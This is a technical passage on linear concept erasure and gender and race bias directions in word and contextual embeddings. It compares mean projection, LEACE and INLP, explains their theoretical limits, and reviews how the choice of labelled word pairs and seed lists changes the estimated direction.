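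The theorem is about loss, and a linear classifier can still have above-chance accuracy when the group means are equal. Suppose group A has the values −1, −1 and 2, and group B has 1, 1 and −2. Both means are zero, yet a cut-off at zero classifies four of the six correctly. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, make a similar point about AUC, that a linear score can still be informative about rank when the means are equal. But a logistic probe trained to its optimum on such data gives a constant output, so ordinary training would not find the cut-off.

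### One direction for two groups, at most k − 1 for k

Multiplying every vector by a matrix P moves the group means to Pμ_A and Pμ_B. These coincide exactly when Pδ = 0, where δ is the difference between the original means, so the edit need not remove anything else. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues had already proposed projecting out δ, which they called mean projection, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). By the theorem, this method achieves linear guardedness.

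With k groups, all k means must coincide. Every difference between two means is a linear combination of the k − 1 vectors μ₂ − μ₁, μ₃ − μ₁, …, μ_k − μ₁, so removing the subspace they span guards the attribute. This subspace can have fewer than k − 1 dimensions. For example, if the means of three age groups lie on one line, removing a single direction is enough.

This count depends on the number of labels. If someone divides a vocabulary into two groups by tossing a coin, there is still only one difference between the group centroids, and removing that direction still linearly guards the coin-toss labels. That one direction suffices for linear guardedness is therefore no evidence that gender, or any other attribute, has a one-dimensional encoding.

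In a blog post, the research organisation EleutherAI proved that a linear probe can beat the constant guess only if its weights have a positive inner product with the centroid difference δ. The proof assumes a convex loss that falls as the output moves towards the correct label. If the inner product were zero or negative, the probe's average output would be no higher for the group that should score high than for the other group, and the probe could not beat the constant guess, by an argument like the four steps above. Conversely, any weight vector with a positive inner product can beat the constant guess after suitable scaling and a shift.

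Almost every direction in the space therefore has some predictive value. If δ = (1, 1, …, 1) in 300 dimensions, each coordinate predicts the attribute to some degree. The coordinate directions are perpendicular to one another, but removing the single direction δ is enough to prevent every linear probe from predicting the attribute.

### How LEACE makes the smallest change

Projecting out the centroid difference usually changes the vectors more than necessary. Suppose the group means in the correlated example from the previous section (within-group variances of 1, covariance of 0.8) are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The projection turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂), but part of the deleted x₁ can be recovered from x₂, which is correlated with x₁ and has the same mean in both groups. The best linear estimate of x₁ from x₂ is 0.8x₂. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) replaces x₁ with this estimate, giving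 (0.8x₂, x₂).

Both edits make the group means equal. The average squared change is 2 for the projection and 1.36 for LEACE.

In more dimensions, LEACE does this in three steps:

1. Whiten the data: subtract the overall mean, then multiply by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ of all the vectors. Every direction now has variance 1, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
2. Project out the whitened centroid difference or, with more than two groups, the subspace that the whitened differences span.
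3. Undo the whitening and add the mean back.

For a binary attribute, the steps combine into one formula:

new x = x − s(x)δ, where s(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Here μ is the overall mean. LEACE moves every vector along the centroid difference δ, by a distance that depends on the vector's score along Σ⁻¹δ, which is parallel to the linear discriminant C⁻¹δ. In the example, the score is s(x) = (x₁ − 0.8x₂)/2. LEACE therefore uses both of the directions that the previous section treated as alternatives.

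Whitening leads to the smallest change that makes each coordinate of the edited vector uncorrelated with the label, as erasure requires. In whitened coordinates, two linear scores are uncorrelated exactly when their weight vectors are perpendicular, so a perpendicular projection finds the closest approximation to each original coordinate that is uncorrelated with the label. Because it does this for each coordinate separately, weighting some coordinates more heavily would not change the result. Belrose and colleagues prove that the edit minimises the average squared change under every distance that comes from an inner product, including ordinary Euclidean distance.

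Unlike perpendicular projection, LEACE can lengthen a vector. When Belrose and colleagues applied it at every layer of a language model, the vectors in some models grew without limit. They solved this by mixing LEACE with a perpendicular projection whenever the edit would increase the total variance. Any such mixture still sends δ to zero, so it preserves guardedness.

An even smaller edit is possible if the label of every vector is known. EleutherAI's "oracle" version subtracts the mean of each vector's group and adds the overall mean. In the example, this moves every vector in one group by (−1, 0) and every vector in the other by (1, 0), for an average squared change of 1. This version can't be used on unlabelled words or podcasts, whereas LEACE needs labels only for fitting.

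### Iterative nullspace projection

Before this theorem, a common approach was to keep removing classifier directions until none worked. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For a binary attribute, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, and call its weights w₁.
2. Subtract each vector's component along w₁. The vectors now lie in the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors whose inner product with w₁ is zero, so the classifier gives the same output for all of them.
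3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and project out its weights w₂.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing the larger group.
5. Combine the projections into one matrix, which removes every direction found along the way.

With standard training, the weight vector is a weighted sum of the training vectors. After the first projection, no training vector has a component along w₁, so w₂ has none either. Each round therefore removes one more dimension, along a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

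Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the removal because several hyperplanes can each partly separate the groups, so neutralizing one classifier leaves others that can still do so. They ran 35 rounds on word vectors and trained 300 classifiers for BERT embeddings of biographies. They inferred that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace.

The correlated example points to a different reason for the many rounds. After INLP projects out the best classifier's direction, (1, −0.8), all the information left is in the score 0.8x₁ + x₂. The group means on this score are 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 apart, and the variance within each group is

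0.8² + 1² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.92

The standard deviation is about 1.71. A cut-off halfway between the means is therefore 0.47 standard deviations from each, so a new linear classifier is right about 68% of the time. INLP then needs a second round, which reduces every vector to zero because the example has only two dimensions. Projecting out the centroid difference instead leaves x₂, which has the same distribution in both groups, so no classifier does better than chance after one step.

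| Projected out | What remains | Accuracy of a new linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both coordinates | 95% |
| Classifier direction (1, −0.8) | 0.8x₁ + x₂ | 68% |
| Centroid difference (2, 0) | x₂ | 50% |
| Two rounds of INLP | Nothing | 50% |

The first projection fails because the classifier direction is 39 degrees from the centroid difference. When the angle is θ, the projection leaves a fraction sin θ of the centroid difference, here 62%. If the angle were 80 degrees in every round, the difference would shrink by only 1.5% each time, and about a tenth of it would remain after 150 rounds. INLP can therefore take many rounds to remove a single vector, so the number of rounds does not prove that the attribute has that many dimensions.

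Haghighatkhah and colleagues trace the problem with support-vector machines to their reliance on examples near the boundary. Projecting out the resulting direction rules out perfect separation, but a new classifier can still separate the two groups fairly well if most members of one lie in a different place along the boundary from most members of the other. Their method uses every example, and it guarded gender in word vectors with one projection, whereas INLP needed 10 to 15.

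The centroid difference is sensitive to outliers, as the seventh user showed. Equal means still guarantee guardedness in terms of loss, but a cut-off that ignores the outliers may be quite accurate, as in the six-value example above. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore also propose using the difference between Tukey medians. A Tukey median is a point chosen so that every half-space containing it holds as many of the group's members as possible. Projecting out this difference limits how accurate any linear classifier can be, but Tukey medians take a lot of computation in hundreds of dimensions.

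Extra rounds can also damage unrelated information. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) consider the most favourable case, in which some coordinates encode only gender and separate the groups perfectly, while others encode only profession. They prove that a maximum-margin classifier for gender still gives weight to profession if profession helps with the examples closest to the boundary. Using profession moves those examples further from the boundary, which widens the margin even though accuracy was already 100%.

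Suppose the first coordinate encodes gender, the second encodes profession, and a gender classifier has weights (1, 0.5), so it also uses profession. Two people with the same profession have the vectors (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Projecting out the classifier direction gives (0.2, −0.4) and (−1, 2). A profession classifier that uses only the second coordinate gave both people the same score before the projection, but now gives them scores with opposite signs. Later rounds of projection cannot undo this mixing. Kumar and colleagues also show that each further projection shortens the vectors, so enough rounds can reduce them to zero.

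### Equal means, unequal spread

Linear guardedness gives no protection against nonlinear probes. Suppose both groups have mean 0 on some coordinate, with a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 3 in group B. There is no centroid difference to remove, and no linear probe beats a constant guess. But members of group B are usually further from zero, so the rule "group B if the value is beyond ±1.57" is right about 74% of the time. With ten independent coordinates like this, a cut-off on the sum of their squares is right about 99% of the time. A small neural network can easily learn such a rule.

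A linear guarantee can also fail in a larger system. The output probabilities of a multiclass classifier are a nonlinear function of its input, and Belrose and colleagues note that a second classifier trained on those probabilities can recover the erased attribute. Every later layer of a deep network could likewise recover it nonlinearly, so they propose "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at each layer in turn. LEACE is refitted each time because editing one layer changes the vectors that reach the next. This prevents linear recovery of the attribute at every layer, but computation within a layer can still use the attribute nonlinearly.

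Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data was generated, no practical method can protect an embedding against every nonlinear probe while preserving its other content. In the worst case, the data could contain the attribute in encrypted form. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reshapes the embedding gradually and tracks how much useful information is lost at each stage. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete erasure. Its method trains an encoder whose output is independent of the attribute, together with a decoder that reconstructs the original vector from that output and the attribute.

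### What remains on new data

The theorem applies to the means of whatever data the vectors come from, but researchers know only the means of a sample. The estimated centroid difference is δ + ξ, where δ is the population difference and ξ is the sampling error. Projecting out this estimate makes the sample means equal, but the population means still differ by the part of ξ perpendicular to the estimate.

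He and colleagues estimate its size in whitened coordinates, where the variance within each group is about 1. With n examples, a fraction p of them in one group, each coordinate of ξ has variance 1/(np(1 − p)). The projection removes one dimension of this error and leaves the other d − 1, so the squared length of the remaining difference is about

(d − 1) / (np(1 − p))

This holds when the true difference is large compared with the error, and its size then no longer affects the result. With 300 dimensions and 1,000 examples split equally, the formula gives 1.2, so the group means remain about 1.1 standard deviations apart. For normally distributed groups, a probe aligned exactly with this residue would have an AUC of 0.78. With 15,000 examples, the AUC falls to 0.58. A real probe would do worse because it would have to estimate the direction of the residue from its own data.

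Testing on the same data used to fit the projection is misleading in the other direction. In *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, Johansson (2024) considers a classifier that assigns each vector to the group with the nearer mean. The projection makes the two means coincide. Leaving one vector out for testing moves its own group's mean away from it but doesn't change the other group's mean, so the classifier assigns the vector to the wrong group.

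For the six users from the first section, projecting out (2, 0) leaves second coordinates of −2, 0 and 2 for both the women and the men. If the woman at 2 is the test case, the remaining women average −1 and the men average 0, so the classifier labels her male. It also mislabels everyone else except the two users at 0, who are equally far from both means. Leave-one-out accuracy is therefore well below 50%, and it is zero when no vector coincides with its group's mean.

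Accuracy below chance shows that the edited vectors still depend on the labels. Johansson could sometimes reconstruct the original grouping by sorting the vectors into clusters whose members were as dissimilar as possible, even when the original data had no relation to the labels. Fitting the projection on separate examples avoids this problem, but the residue described by He and colleagues remains.

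### One direction for several kinds of entity

Even with perfect estimates, a direction computed from a mixed collection describes only an average. Suppose an embedding contains actors and athletes in equal numbers, with the same share of women in each group. The women's mean minus the men's mean is (1, 1) among actors and (1, −1) among athletes. Across the whole collection, this difference is the average of the two, (1, 0).

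Projecting out this direction makes the overall means for women and men equal, and a linear probe trained on everyone predicts gender no better than chance. But on the second coordinate, the women's mean is still 1 higher than the men's among actors and 1 lower among athletes. These differences cancel when actors and athletes are pooled. If the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, a probe trained on actors alone predicts gender correctly about 84% of the time.

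When the groups differ in size, removing the pooled direction leaves more of the difference in the smaller group. With 90% actors and 10% athletes, the pooled direction is (1, 0.8). Removing it leaves about 11% of the length of the difference among actors and 99% among athletes.

LEACE has the same limit, because it also removes only the pooled centroid difference. He and colleagues prove that LEACE erases the difference within a subgroup only if that difference is parallel to the pooled one. If the differences in two subgroups are not parallel to each other, at least one subgroup keeps some linear information about the attribute.

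Ravfogel and colleagues recognised in their own work that a set of biographies can be guarded for gender as a whole while gender is still readable within the nurses' biographies. In a variant of INLP, they trained each round's classifier on a single profession chosen at random. Some of this variant's extra rounds may remove real differences that don't appear in the pooled means. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) measures this leakage directly by training separate probes within each class of the task, alongside a nonlinear probe.

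### When the attribute is tied to a task

The actors and athletes had the same share of women. If the shares differ, the centroid difference also contains the difference between the kinds themselves. He and colleagues separate these parts. Let E be the embedding, Z the attribute (1 for women) and W another label, such as profession. Let q be the fraction of examples with W = 1. For each value w of W, let c_w be the covariance of E with Z among the examples with W = w, μ_w their mean embedding, and ρ_w the share of women among them. Then

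Cov(E, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

For a binary attribute, the left side is the centroid difference multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is now the overall share of women. The first two terms come from differences between women and men in the same profession. The last term comes from differences between the professions, and it grows with both the gap in their shares of women and the gap between their mean embeddings.

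In a hypothetical collection of half nurses and half surgeons, 90% of the nurses and 10% of the surgeons are women. Being a nurse adds 2 to the first coordinate of the embedding, and being a woman adds 1 to the second. The within-profession terms sum to (0, 0.09) and the between-profession term is (0.4, 0.16), so the covariance between gender and the embedding is (0.4, 0.25). Dividing by 0.25, the variance of the gender label, gives a centroid difference of (1.6, 1). Most of its length comes from profession, and it is 58 degrees away from (0, 1), the difference between a woman and a man in the same job.

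Any linear edit that removes only this direction leaves a multiple of the score x₁ − 1.6x₂:

| Group | Share of collection | Mean before | Mean score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women nurses | 45% | (2, 1) | 0.4 |
| Men nurses | 5% | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Women surgeons | 5% | (0, 1) | −1.6 |
| Men surgeons | 45% | (0, 0) | 0 |

Women and men now have the same overall average, 0.2, so the edit has guarded gender across the whole collection. Within each profession, however, the men average 1.6 more than the women, and a linear probe could use this difference to predict gender. The edit has also damaged the information about profession. Female nurses and male surgeons, who make up 90% of the collection, were 2 apart on the profession coordinate but are 0.4 apart on the remaining score.

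He and colleagues prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. Call an embedding task-conditionally guarded if gender is linearly guarded among the nurses and also among the surgeons. The proof takes any linear score of such an embedding:

1. Women and men nurses have the same average score, g₁. Women and men surgeons also share an average, g₀.
2. Let π₁ be the fraction of women who are nurses and π₀ the fraction of men who are. The women's overall average is g₀ + π₁(g₁ − g₀), and the men's is g₀ + π₀(g₁ − g₀).
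3. The two averages differ by (π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀).
4. Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Either π₁ = π₀, so that gender and profession are unassociated, or g₁ = g₀, so that the score has the same average for nurses and surgeons.

If the task and the attribute are associated, an embedding can therefore have at most two of three properties: global guardedness, task-conditional guardedness and a linear task signal. The decomposition gives the same result, because global guardedness sets its left side to zero. The within-profession terms must then cancel the part carried by profession, so they cannot both be zero if the professions' means differ.

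The conflict remains under stronger global erasure. He et al. extend the proof to embeddings that are independent of the attribute, so that even a nonlinear probe cannot predict the attribute from the embedding alone. If such an embedding retains any information about a task associated with the attribute, it must reveal something about the attribute to anyone who knows the task label. This can also happen when the task and the attribute are not associated. Suppose gender and profession are independent coin tosses, and the embedding records only whether they match. The embedding and the profession together determine gender exactly, even though the embedding alone reveals nothing about it.

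He and colleagues respond with task-conditional LEACE, which applies the LEACE calculation to the within-group covariances c₀ and c₁, which span at most two directions. The method keeps the attribute information carried by the task label. In the example, it removes the second coordinate and preserves the full gap of 2 between nurses and surgeons. Women's and men's overall means still differ because 90% of the nurses are women, so gender can still be guessed from profession. The method suits cases where the recipient is meant to learn the task label anyway. If average scores should be the same for women and men overall, global guardedness is the right target, even though it allows leakage within professions.

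Estimating c₀ and c₁ separately also takes more data. In one collection of 19,237 chest X-rays that He and colleagues study, the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute is the presence of a chest tube. Only 170 of the 16,041 images without a collapsed lung show a tube, so sampling error can leave a much larger residue in that group than in the collection as a whole.

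## How the choice of labelled examples changes the direction

The theorems in the previous section assume a fixed set of labels. In practice, researchers choose the labelled examples, and a different choice can change the direction even if the embedding and the method stay the same. Most direct tests of this come from 2016 to 2022 and used fixed word vectors. These tests are now dated, but researchers who study newer, contextual models still have to choose labelled examples.

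### The ten pairs of 2016

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested each of their ten gender pairs, such as "she" and "he", on words from crowd-workers. The workers gave words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that reflect stereotypes, such as "sewing" or "football". From each category, the researchers kept the 50 female and 50 male words suggested most often. They classified a word as female if its vector was closer to the pair's female word than to its male word.

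*Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) tested the same pairs in the same Google News embedding on 58 words for personality traits. The words came from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 list of traits that people considered desirable in women ("compassionate") or in men ("assertive"). The paper measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

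| Pair | Crowd words, by definition | Crowd words, stereotyped | Bem traits (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% | 0.35 |
| her–his | 84% | 87% | 0.37 |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% | 0.07 |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% | −0.03 |
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% | 0.14 |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% | 0.03 |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% | 0.45 |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% | 0.39 |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% | −0.08 |
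| female–male | 84% | 75% | 0.01 |

Every pair does well on the crowd's words, but half are close to chance on the traits, including "daughter" and "son", the best pair on the crowd's stereotyped words. This is probably because the words people suggest most often are strongly gendered, so even quite different directions put them on the same side. Trait words probably lie closer to the boundary, where the exact direction matters more.

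### Changing the pair

Zhang and colleagues also scored 320 professions with one pair at a time, using three scoring rules. The first is the difference between two cosines, which is what both direct bias and a word's WEAT score equal when there is only one pair. The second, relational inner product association (RIPA), projects the word's vector onto the difference between the pair's vectors. The third counts how many of a word's 100 nearest gender-neutral neighbours lean towards each gender.

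Even the sign of a profession's score often depended on which of the ten pairs was used. Agreement between the pairs, measured with a multi-rater kappa, was 0.45 for the cosine rule, 0.42 for RIPA and 0.29 for the neighbour count. Only about a quarter of the professions had the same sign with all ten pairs under the cosine rule and RIPA, and fewer than 15% did under the neighbour count. With RIPA, "surgeon" scores as male with the pair "she" and "he" but as female with "woman" and "man".

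These reversals matter because they were not limited to scores near zero. On average, 66–71% of changes of pair moved a profession's score by more than one standard deviation, which Zhang and colleagues had estimated from 48,088 common words. Capitalising the pair also changed the signs. Those from "gal" and "guy" agreed with those from "Gal" and "Guy" at a kappa of only 0.03, compared with 0.65 for "she" and "he" under the cosine rule.

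The angles between the directions explain much of the disagreement. The differences for the ten pairs had an average cosine of 0.5 with one another. That is high for an embedding, where the differences between randomly paired words have an average cosine of 0.00, but it still corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two directions give a word opposite signs if it lies between the boundaries where their signs change. If words pointed equally often in every direction, this would happen to 60/180 of them, or one third. In the experiment, replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" reversed the RIPA sign of 91 professions, or 28%.

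Changing the pair mattered more than switching between the two similar formulas, the cosine rule and RIPA. When the pair was the same, the two formulas agreed on the signs with an average kappa of 0.83.

### Changing the seed words

Many studies define a group with a list of words, called seeds, instead of a single pair. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed lists from 18 highly cited papers. They tested the lists on word2vec embeddings of four collections: New York Times articles, Wikipedia articles, Goodreads reviews of romance books, and Goodreads reviews of history and biography books. They trained 20 models on resampled versions of each collection.

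Antoniak and Mimno tested how the choice of word list could affect a study of whether reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They compared several published lists of female words with the average vector of a list of unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results for romance, but their results for history and biography varied widely. Some lists showed no significant difference between the genres and others showed a large one, so the study's conclusion would depend on the list. Because the test used only female words, it does not measure how far a different choice of words would turn a female–male direction.

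The lists differ partly in the kinds of words they contain. One "female" list includes "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite", so a direction built from it would already contain occupational stereotypes, and using it to test occupations for stereotypes would be circular. One list for domestic work has a similar problem because it contains the gendered words "mom" and "mum".

Antoniak and Mimno also measured how well a direction separates the two word lists that define it. They ranked the whole vocabulary by cosine similarity with the direction, then took the difference between the two lists' average ranks, scaled to run from 0 to 1. For two pairs of lists labelled "female" and "male", this "coherence" was 0.909 when the lists consisted of family words such as "sister" and "brother", but 0.375 when they included "countrywoman", "sororal" and "witches" on one side and "countryman", "fraternal"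 and "wizards" on the other.

Pairing the same words differently can change the pair-PCA direction, though not the centroid difference. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the 2016 gender pairs, the first component no longer dominated. When they shuffled pairs for social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", the first component explained more of the variance than before.

Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt Antoniak and Mimno's experiments without the original code and reproduced most of the results, including the variation between female lists. They only partly reproduced the finding that the first component explains less variance when the two seed lists are similar, for which Antoniak and Mimno had reported a correlation of −0.67 with artificial lists on Wikipedia. They found the same trend for Wikipedia and the New York Times, but almost none, or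 a slightly positive one, for the book reviews.

### When one label covers two things

In Spanish, every noun is masculine or feminine. "Enfermera" is feminine because it means a female nurse, but "agua" (water) is feminine only grammatically. A direction computed from nouns labelled "feminine" and "masculine" therefore mixes grammar with social meaning. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) reports that the grammatical part can be larger, and that replacing inflected words with their dictionary forms before training may weaken both effects.

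Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, estimated two directions for Spanish and French word vectors:

1. For semantic gender, they applied PCA to pairs such as "mujer" (woman) and "hombre" (man).
2. For grammatical gender, they applied linear discriminant analysis to about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine common nouns. Most of these nouns have no partner of the other gender, so PCA on pairs was not an option.
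3. They projected the grammatical direction out of the semantic one.

The discriminant predicted a noun's grammatical gender with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French. The cosine between the two directions was 0.389, an angle of about 67 degrees, so the third step turns the semantic direction by about 23 degrees.

Most of the inanimate Spanish nouns that Zhou and colleagues plotted lie near zero on the corrected direction. Male and female forms of occupations lie on opposite sides, but the female forms lie further from zero. Each form leans towards its own gender by definition, so Zhou and colleagues measure bias in an occupation by the difference in how strongly the two forms are associated with their own genders.

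Zhou and colleagues' correction makes the semantic direction perpendicular to the discriminant direction, which does not guarantee that masculine and feminine inanimate nouns score equally on average. For that, the semantic direction must be perpendicular to the difference between their means.

*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, June 2026) makes the same comparison in contextual models. Xiao and Li used four pretrained models to compute vectors for almost 6,000 inanimate nouns in each of Spanish and French. They estimated the grammatical gender direction in three ways and projected it out. They then measured how much of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns disappeared, and how much of the gap between the two forms of 100 occupations, such as "actor" and "actriz", remained.

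| Direction removed | Share of noun gap removed | Share of occupation gap kept |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid difference | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Support-vector machine | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Linear discriminant | 0.44 | 0.87 |

Xiao and Li conclude that the centroid difference is the best estimator. Its lead on nouns is almost automatic, because projecting it out makes the group means equal, apart from sampling error. The noun score is also hard to interpret because they define it in two ways. One definition measures the remaining gap along the removed direction, where it would be zero for every method. The other measures the gap along a semantic gender direction, and only this definition could give the values in the table. It is also unclear how much of the occupation gap should remain, since "actor" and "actriz" differ in grammatical gender as well as in meaning.

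Xiao and Li also compared fixed templates, which described a noun as something mentioned or observed in a text, with natural contexts taken from Wikipedia. The unweighted templates removed more of the noun gap in all six combinations of language and model, by between 0.7 and 1.6 percentage points. On the combined score that Xiao and Li chose as their main measure, the templates scored higher in three combinations and Wikipedia scored higher in the other three. These results only partly support their conclusion that the templates give the purest direction and surpass every natural variant.

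### A Dutch model and sentences that state gender

The studies described so far held the embedding fixed. *Is She Even Relevant?*, published in May 2026 by researchers at Tilburg University, instead varied the embedding and kept the labelled words fixed. The researchers trained a Dutch BERT model from scratch on 508 books and fitted a new support-vector direction to the same words at each saved checkpoint. The labels came from gendered pairs such as "koning" (king) and "koningin" (queen), with up to 200 occurrences of each word. The researchers left out "zij", which means both "she" and "they", and "haar", which means both "her" and "hair".

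The classifier began at chance, exceeded 68% accuracy after two passes through the training data, and levelled off above 92% after about twenty. The researchers kept all occurrences of a word together when they split the data, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising words it had trained on. A classifier using only the best coordinate reached 77%, but removing that coordinate hardly affected the full classifier. The researchers infer that gender is distributed across many dimensions, but a single direction with weights on many coordinates would give the same result.

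They then used the direction on 5,148 short sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" (the woman is a plumber). They projected the profession's vector, not the subject's, onto the direction and counted the result as correct if its sign matched the subject's gender. Accuracy was 82.5% when the subject fitted the stereotype for the profession and 43.7% when it did not. For female subjects in typically male professions, accuracy was 83% if the job title had a female suffix, as in "directrice", and 9% if it did not.

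Restating these accuracies as the share of titles that score as male shows how little the subject matters:

| Profession and title | Male subject | Female subject |
|---|---|---|
| Typically male, no suffix | 93% | 91% |
| Typically female, no suffix | 40% | 40% |
| Typically male, female suffix | not tested | 17% |
| Typically female, female suffix | not tested | 3% |

When the word has no suffix, changing the subject from a man to a woman barely changes the share. The score depends on the profession and the suffix, even though the sentence states the person's gender.

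The exact percentages may be unreliable because the score formula leaves out the classifier's constant b, so a score of zero need not lie on the classifier's boundary. A misplaced cut-off could make too many titles score as male overall. It could also hide a small shift due to the subject, but it could not by itself explain why typically male professions score as male more often than typically female ones. Comparing the raw scores of the same title after "man" and "woman" would avoid the problem, because b cancels.

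The subject may have a weak effect because the model does not carry the subject's gender into the profession's vector, or because it stores that gender along a direction that the labelled words do not reveal. Words like "koningin" (queen) are gendered in themselves, whereas "loodgieter" (plumber) has to get its gender from the sentence. The researchers acknowledge that their direction may mix word endings with stereotypes. Zhou and colleagues' correction doesn't transfer to Dutch because Dutch does not systematically mark inanimate nouns as masculine or feminine. The study examined only internal vectors of a small model, so it does not establish how that model or a larger one would behave in translation or conversation.

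### More than two groups

A direction estimated from two groups has no defined meaning for a third. Marathi has masculine, feminine and neuter genders, but Kirtane and Anand computed its gender direction from masculine–feminine pairs, as they did for Hindi. One of their measures is the correlation between how strongly the male forms of occupations resemble other male words and how strongly the female forms resemble other female words. A higher correlation means less bias. Removing the direction raised the correlation in Hindi but lowered it in Marathi, from 42.5% to 21.5% or 23.8%, depending on the version of PCA. Kirtane and Anand suggest that full removal damages words that are gendered by definition, but did not test whether the neuter gender contributed to the drop.

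Suppose three racial groups have mean vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 3), and a neutral word lies at (0, 0). A direction computed from the first two groups is horizontal, so the third group scores 0 on it, as the neutral word does. Projecting out this direction moves the means of the first two groups to (0, 0) but leaves the third at (0, 3), where a linear probe can still distinguish that group from the others.

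Bolukbasi and colleagues allowed for this case in 2016 with "defining sets" of any size. Their method treats each set's mean like a pair's midpoint and keeps as many leading components as the researcher chooses. But the words still have to distinguish the groups, and the census data on names can't distinguish some US racial categories. Antoniak and Mimno found a coherence of 0.910 for lists of descriptions such as "asian" and "caucasian", but only 0.050 for lists of "Black" and "White" surnames, both of which included Harris and Robinson.

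Labels for women and men contain no information about how non-binary people differ from both, so placing non-binary people at the midpoint would be an assumption. It would also give words for non-binary people the same score as words unrelated to gender. Antoniak and Mimno warn that treating gender as two extremes can distort the data and entrench the categories. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, acknowledge that the standard word pairs assume binary gender and call for measures that include non-binary and intersectional identities.

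Combining attributes creates groups that separate directions can miss. Take four equally large groups, with an embedding in which the third coordinate is specific to Black women:

| Group | Mean vector | Score left after removing both directions |
|---|---|---|
| White men | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| White women | (1, 0, 0) | −0.5 |
| Black men | (0, 1, 0) | −0.5 |
| Black women | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |

The centroid difference for gender is (1, 0, 0.5), and for race it is (0, 1, 0.5). Removing both directions leaves only the score x₃ − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. Women and men have the same average score, as do Black and white people, but women score 0.5 lower than men among white people and 0.5 higher among Black people. Making the means of all four groups equal requires removing three directions, which in this example is the entire space. To estimate those directions, researchers need labels for each combination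 of gender and race, not just each attribute.

### Does averaging many pairs solve the problem?

Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten word pairs to cancel out the peculiarities of each, such as the words' other meanings, associations particular to one pair, and chance variation in word counts.

A short calculation supports them. Suppose that pair differences have length 1 and an average cosine of r with one another. If two researchers each average n separate pairs of this kind, the cosine between their averages is about

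nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Zhang and colleagues found r = 0.5. At that value, the directions from two single pairs are 60 degrees apart. Two directions that each average ten pairs are about 25 degrees apart, and with 23 pairs each, the angle falls to about 17 degrees.

Du, Fang and Nguyen provide the best test of the idea, using 23 gender pairs on embeddings of Wikipedia and two Reddit forums. They trained each embedding from 32 different random starting points and averaged the scores. They measured the consistency of the pairs with Cronbach's alpha, for which 0.7 is the usual minimum acceptable value. Most results met this threshold, although the values varied with the corpus, the training algorithm and the scoring rule.

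Alpha can be acceptable even when single pairs disagree. If all the pairs' scores vary equally, alpha follows the formula above, with r as the average correlation between scores. With 23 pairs, alpha reaches 0.7 when r is only 0.09. An acceptable alpha therefore means the average is fairly stable, but a researcher who relied on one pair could get a very different answer.

Averaging removes what differs from pair to pair but keeps anything that all the pairs share besides the attribute. Family words may share associations with home life, and first names with age or ethnicity. Dev and Phillips' direction from first names, for example, differed from the one based on gendered word pairs. When recommender audits train on only the "most biased" users, adding more such users improves the description of those users but not of everyone else.

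Du and colleagues tested whether the scores are consistent but left open whether they measure gender bias. A high alpha doesn't show that they do, because pairs that share the same unwanted content also give consistent scores. It is more informative to compare directions from different kinds of labels, such as pronouns, family words and names. Antoniak and Mimno likewise recommend testing every seed list against alternatives with different properties before drawing conclusions from it.

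## Tests that remove the direction and try to recover the attribute

The equal-means theorem applies only to linear probes, and only after the centroid difference has been removed. Researchers have also tested how much of the attribute other methods can recover, and what happens when they remove a different direction. In these experiments, they edit the embeddings, then train a new classifier or run a clustering algorithm on the result.

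### Clusters and neighbours after debiasing

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested word vectors from two methods for removing gender. Hard-Debiased is the edited Google News embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues released, in which neutral words have no component along the pair-PCA direction. GN-GloVe (gender-neutral GloVe, 2018) instead changes the training to push gender information into the last coordinate, which users can then drop, and to encourage the other coordinates of neutral words to be perpendicular to a gender direction.

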